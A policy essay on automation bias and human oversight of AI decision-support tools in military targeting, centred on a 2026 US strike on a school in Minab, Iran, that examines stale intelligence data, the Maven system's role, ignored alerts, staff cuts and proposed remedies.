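International commitments mention the problem but leave the remedy to each country. The clearest clause is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. States that endorse it agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. It also sets no standard for the training, so a state could meet it with a slide presentation, which would probably do little to reduce that risk.

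Working drafts in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also included measures against automation bias among operators. But those talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, and they have not produced a binding text.

Britain's rules have a wider scope. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, applies to AI throughout the armed forces and the ministry, including software that only gives advice. It makes named people responsible for managing an AI system's risks throughout its life. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the senior officers responsible for AI and an ethics panel that has provided "scrutiny and challenge" since 2021. The panel advises on principles and policies, so it will not be available to a watch officer who doubts a target.

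The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it misses decision-support systems, because it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks plans. For example, the directive covers a Patriot battery that waits for an operator's approval, but not a planning tool that recommends a strike for an officer to approve on a screen.

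The exclusion is based on the assumption that a person who makes the final decision still uses her own judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has already influenced that decision by selecting what she sees. They would extend the directive to make one named person accountable for each engagement involving such a system, have lawyers review the software as they would a weapon, and require developers to keep readable records of how it reached its recommendations.

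These systems are still subject to rules despite the gap in one directive. The law of war applies whatever software a staff uses, and CSET notes that the Pentagon has lengthy guidance on responsible AI. Congress has also ordered a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. But there is no enforceable requirement specific to decision support. Naming one accountable person would help investigators afterwards, but the experiments with pilots give little reason to expect that it would make that person check the system's output more.

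In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" force. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. In September, Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force would still need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators were comfortable with AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision.

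### The case for speed

The Pentagon has good reasons to want faster decisions. A missile crew that hesitates may lose a ship, and a staff that takes an hour to divert aircraft from a bombed airfield may leave them without fuel. If two similar forces meet and one consistently decides faster, the slower one may spend the battle reacting. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft in the 2026 war against Iran. That is one commander's judgement, but human errors and delays can kill people, as the machine's errors can.

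Faster planning helps most when decision-making is the main source of delay. If drafting a plan takes one minute instead of 19, but the aircraft still need two hours to reach the target, the strike arrives 18 minutes sooner. With a five-minute check of the plan, it still arrives 13 minutes sooner. Even those 13 minutes may not matter if the target is a building that the enemy isn't firing from. A force defending against an incoming missile may not have five minutes for a check.

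Faster software could free up time for better checking, but organisations tend to spend that time on more work. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), the MASH captain whose team used to need up to an hour for one task says that the tool let them complete "five or more additional taskings". He does not describe using the saved time to examine the plan. CSET warns of the same habit, in which leaders assume that faster software means they need fewer people. A commander who wants some of the time for checking has to reserve it in advance by setting a staffing level or a minimum interval before a planned strike.

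### Checks that cost no time in action

An age limit for images is one of several checks that a staff can mostly prepare in ordinary weeks, leaving only a short step for the emergency:

| Done beforehand | Left for the moment of decision |
|---|---|
| Testers find the conditions in which the tool fails | The screen shows a warning in those conditions and no others |
| The commander sets a maximum age for images of each type of target | The software holds back any target with an older image |
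| Analysts compare database entries with recent evidence, area by area | The officer sees when a person last confirmed the entry |
| The commander decides which threats justify automatic firing | The crew switches a rehearsed setting on or off |
| The staff agree who may order a pause, and in what words | One person says them |

The third row takes the most work. Suppose a command has 10,000 possible targets on file and an analyst needs 30 minutes to confirm each one. Ten analysts working 40 hours a week would finish in about 12 and a half weeks, which is possible in peacetime but not on the first night of a war. They could start with buildings near schools and hospitals, where an outdated entry would do the most harm.

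Each of these steps can also reject good recommendations. A strict limit on the age of images might hold back hundreds of genuine targets after a week of cloud, and the staff would be tempted to switch it off. They should discover this problem in an exercise and decide before a crisis who may relax the limit and for which targets.

Some facts about a target cannot be confirmed far in advance. An analyst can confirm in March that a building is a barracks, but not that it will still be one in November, or that no civilians will be inside then. Somebody still has to check the target again shortly before a planned strike, and the commander can allow time for this check when planning the fuel and weapons.

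## The Minab school strike of 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had been a school for about ten years, but the US military's target database still listed it as part of the naval base next door.

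The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Most public information about the decision therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. They disagree about whether the Maven Smart System, the software that helped staff choose targets, contributed to the mistake.

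### How US forces used Maven in Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Staff can now ask it for every target of one kind, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank the results by importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). After a strike, Maven can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

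Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024. Accounts of its role in Iran differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to find points of interest for intelligence officers. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike.

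US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's target list was therefore about three times the daily average, but staff could prepare much of it in advance because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war.

The Minab base was probably on a list that US Central Command had built up over decades. The armed forces call such a site a deliberate target because staff select it before the operation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Maven has had trouble with that task. Pentagon data published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times show that it correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In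 conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. But in the published accounts of the strike, Maven used a label already in the database, and nobody has reported that it misread an image of the school.

### An old label and a lost correction

The school building was once part of a base belonging to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but an analyst could have learned without secret sources that it had become a school. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a play area on Google Earth images from 2017. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

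The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, sent Central Command data that still coded the building as military, according to people briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings. They told The New York Times that officers at Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. The DIA had paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

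The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one.

An analyst noticed the change and recorded it as early as 2019, according to press reports summarised in a July letter from 25 senators (U.S. Senate, 2026). The analyst wrote that the former naval site now looked like a school, but entered the note in a digital tool with no link to the target database. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years, and nobody updated the database.

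The senators treated these reports as unconfirmed. A US official gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), saying that the analyst's discovery was not widely enough known across the agencies and staffs. The official also said the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

If these accounts are right, someone correctly challenged the record more than six years before the strike, when there was no time pressure. The challenge failed because nobody with the power to change the database had to answer it. Unlike a monitoring pilot, an intelligence analyst cannot take over when a challenge goes unanswered, and she may never learn whether anyone read her note. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon in July what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target,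 and what review should follow.

The later reviews may have made matters worse. A planner who saw that colleagues had reviewed a target several times could reasonably have considered it well confirmed, even if every review had started from the same old entry. Comparing separate systems helped American officers reject false missile warnings in 1980. At Minab, the correct information was in a separate system, but nobody compared that system with the database.

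### Warnings that the intelligence was old

Staff apparently had another chance shortly before the war. Common Dreams reports that three sources told CNN senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". These alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

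Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. The alerts apparently warned that the information was old, not that the building was a school, so the commanders may not have known it was one. But they would probably have found out if they had compared the information with recent images.

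Central Command's officers were also responsible for checking what the DIA sent them. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update the target with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that US joint targeting doctrine also requires current data and does not let officers simply accept a code inherited from a database.

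Another step, called target vetting, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

Reviewers also normally take a last look at deliberate targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a software comparison of old and new satellite images, pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. They said a reviewer who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it.

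Most of these checks depended on somebody becoming suspicious of a file that looked consistent. Software can calculate the age of the intelligence from a date and issue an alert without anyone being suspicious. This makes the alert a good check for a busy staff, provided they have to act on it.

### The strike and the number of dead

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., teachers in Minab called parents to come and collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Just Security puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m.

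Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission counted two. Just Security reports three strikes on the compound and says the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the surviving children. If that account is right, investigators would need to establish whether anyone could have seen the result of the first strike in time to stop the others.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. ProPublica reports that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of one striking next to the school. Officials told The New York Times that by 11 March the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in June he still said, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads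 Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

The death toll is less certain:

| Source | Number killed |
|---|---|
| Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm | 157 to 168 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Iranian state media, as AP reports it | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports it | 168 children and 14 adults |
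| Iranian officials, to The New York Times | At least 175 |

Airwars has the best-documented figure because it identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. The two versions of the state media figure are hard to reconcile, perhaps because some reports mistook a total of 168 for the number of children. The senators' letter seems to combine figures from different sources, since it gives about 120 children and at least 175 dead in all.

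### What the Pentagon has withheld

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that a US strike had hit the school. The usual third stage is a DIA review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but nobody had ordered one by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

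A general from outside Central Command ran that investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command then kept for further examination. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved in the strike, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used those interviews to avoid similar mistakes.

Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). On 17 November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, and they still had to rely on the evidence available to outsiders.

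The missing findings also matter for the legal question. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security's analysis, published in March before CNN reported the alerts, considered a conviction unlikely because nobody in the targeting process seemed to have known that the building was a school. It suggested that dereliction of duty, a military offence that does not require intent, was a more realistic charge. Proof that commanders had ignored the alerts would make negligence easier to establish, but it would not show that they meant to hit a school.

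### Did officers trust Maven too much?

The main evidence of automation bias comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the unreleased Pentagon review. Officials familiar with the findings described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, a compressed schedule and heavy reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the school as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes.

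These sources took part in the review, so they were in a good position to know. But the phrase "too much confidence" doesn't specify what information the officers had. By Jovchevski and colleagues' strict definition, this was automation bias only if the officers had a recent image and time to look at it. If their screens showed only the old label, they trusted an inaccurate database and might just as easily have made the same mistake with a printed list.

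Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven moving targets through the process faster than people can validate them. One strike is not enough to establish that, especially since the building was on file long before the war. Speed could still have contributed, because if a staff can assemble 1,000 targets in the time it once needed for 100, each target will get less attention unless commanders add reviewers or start earlier.

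### Would any process have passed on the old data?

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called a common human one. Albergotti's sources, former military officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign, likewise blamed the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. Lawfare also blames the Pentagon, not the presence of AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, but its position is consistent with what these officials said.

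The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a precedent that did not involve modern AI. American aircraft struck the embassy during the Kosovo war and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much to do.

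Belgrade shows that old data can cause such a strike without AI, but not that the Minab strike would have happened without it. Planners with a slower process might have chosen fewer targets for the first day or had time to compare images. The officials who cleared AI of blame in March spoke before the reports of the 2019 note, the alerts and the Pentagon review's criticism of over-reliance.

Software can also make an inherited error more convincing. Just Security suggests that if Maven took over the old code without checking it, it may have made the target look more carefully analyzed than it was. A building on a ranked list beside confirmed missile sites looks like a better-supported target than the same building in a file last updated years ago. It is not known whether this affected anyone at Central Command.

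Albergotti adds that AI could have prevented the strike, since software can compare satellite images or search the internet for a school far faster than people can. This is plausible, and a good reason not to reject such tools altogether because of Minab. But software finds a discrepancy only if somebody gives it the newer image or the public listing to compare with the old entry.

### Did commanders override a check that worked?

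According to CNN, the system produced a useful warning and the commanders went ahead anyway. If so, more training for junior analysts would not have changed the decision. The decision also would not be automation bias in the usual sense, because the commanders ignored one automated output (the alert) while acting on another (the target list).

How much blame commanders deserve for ignoring alerts depends on how many targets carried one. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian buildings since the last review. If 900 targets carry an alert, including all five, only one alert in 180 points to a civilian building, and commanders may get used to ignoring them. If only 50 targets carry an alert, including all five, one alert in ten points to a civilian building, and ignoring them all is much harder to defend.

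Even 900 alerts might have been manageable. Re-vetting those targets at half an hour each would take 450 hours, which twenty analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish in just under two days. The real work may have been slower, and The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything before the war began. But the senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The attacker at Minab also chose when to strike, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a minute at most to decide.

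The commanders may have had a legitimate reason for haste, such as a fear of losing surprise, and the law requires them to verify targets only as far as is feasible. But the school was a fixed building that satellites could photograph, and the commanders could have left it off the list and still struck the naval base, which Just Security considers a lawful target. Taking time to check a mobile missile launcher would carry a much larger risk of losing the target, because the launcher might leave at any moment.

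### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All three explanations could be true of the same strike. The old label created the error, Maven may have made it more persuasive, and commanders may have dismissed the warning that would have exposed it. The Pentagon's records could show how much each contributed:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Remedy before a war |
|---|---|---|
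| **Automation bias** | Officers could open a recent image, but approved the target without looking or in spite of what they saw | Practise with outdated targets that instructors have planted |
| **Stale data** | Officers who see the same database entry without Maven approve it just as often | Link analysts' notes to the target database, and make a named office answer each one |
| **Leaders overriding a check** | Messages show that commanders saw the alert, had time to act on it and went ahead | Block the target until somebody re-vets it or a named commander signs a waiver |

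Maven's logs should show which images officers opened and for how long, but finding out what an officer would have done without Maven would take an experiment. Researchers could give experienced targeting officers files on real but old targets, some of which had since become schools or clinics. The files should also include some valid targets that look odd. Half the officers would see the targets as Maven recommendations, and the other half would see the same targets on a plain list. If the Maven group approved more of the outdated targets, the way the software presents targets would be part of the problem.

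The right remedy depends on what went wrong. If officers had a recent image and didn't look at it, an instructor can teach them to describe the image before reading the label. If no recent image reached them, that training would not help, and the money would be better spent on connecting databases and updating old entries. Neither measure would stop a commander who had decided that the attack could not wait.

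A rule that blocks any target that has an alert addresses that last problem more directly. The commander can still proceed, but she must record a reason, which another officer can see and object to. She might still sign 900 waivers in an afternoon. An exercise before the war could test for this by timing the signatures and planting a few targets that no commander should approve. It would also show whether the rule blocked so many genuine targets that staff would want to switch it off.

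### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* reports these figures, citing an internal Pentagon report and Admiral Cooper.

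The centre had been updating "no-strike lists", which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm, told AP that the cuts stopped this work. Even if the target database was wrong, an officer could have identified the school by comparing the database with an accurate no-strike list and finding the same building on both. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general described the department's civilian protection efforts as largely "inactive".

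The cuts cannot explain why the record was wrong, because the label was out of date by about 2016, long before the centre existed. Bryant, who lost his job in the cuts and is a fierce critic of them, also said that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date when he worked there. His account weakens the case that a full staff would certainly have saved the school. A current defence official told The Intercept that the department's leaders would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. The cuts probably removed one of the better chances of catching the error, but nobody can say how good that chance was.

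While it cut these staff, the Pentagon was developing AI to do some of their work. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant reduced the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97%. The published account does not compare the accuracy of these assessments with that of human ones. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was also understaffed, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, the month of the strike, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

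### What has changed since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, explains that the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for refreshing targets before a strike.

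These sensible improvements address the age of the data, but Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst removes a school from one strike list but nobody fixes the underlying entry, the next staff to use it could make the same mistake. Better flags also do little if commanders can bypass them as easily as CNN's sources say they did in February. An officer who knows that Maven now looks for civilian buildings may also take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is safe to strike.

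At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their concern whichever explanation is right, because the process apparently included several human reviews and none of them stopped the strike. Congress has not yet closed the gap in the Pentagon's rules on decision-support systems.

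### Maven's earlier record in Somalia

*Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it (Shabibi, 2026). Because US forces have used Maven for longer in Somalia, its record there is one way to test supporters' argument that military AI can reduce harm to civilians by making strikes more precise.

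The analysis does not show that Maven caused the increase. The military does not disclose which strikes used the software, so Shabibi could not compare those strikes with the others. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm with or without AI. The finding is still a fair challenge to the claim that Maven has proved safer, which the public evidence does not support either.

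Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim that they were civilians.

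If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating it as a threat. NORAD's radars had the same limitation in 1979, when they could track space debris but not establish whether it was a threat. To find out whether Maven has made such mistakes more or less common, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the software under the same rules of engagement. The Pentagon would first have to disclose which strikes used it.
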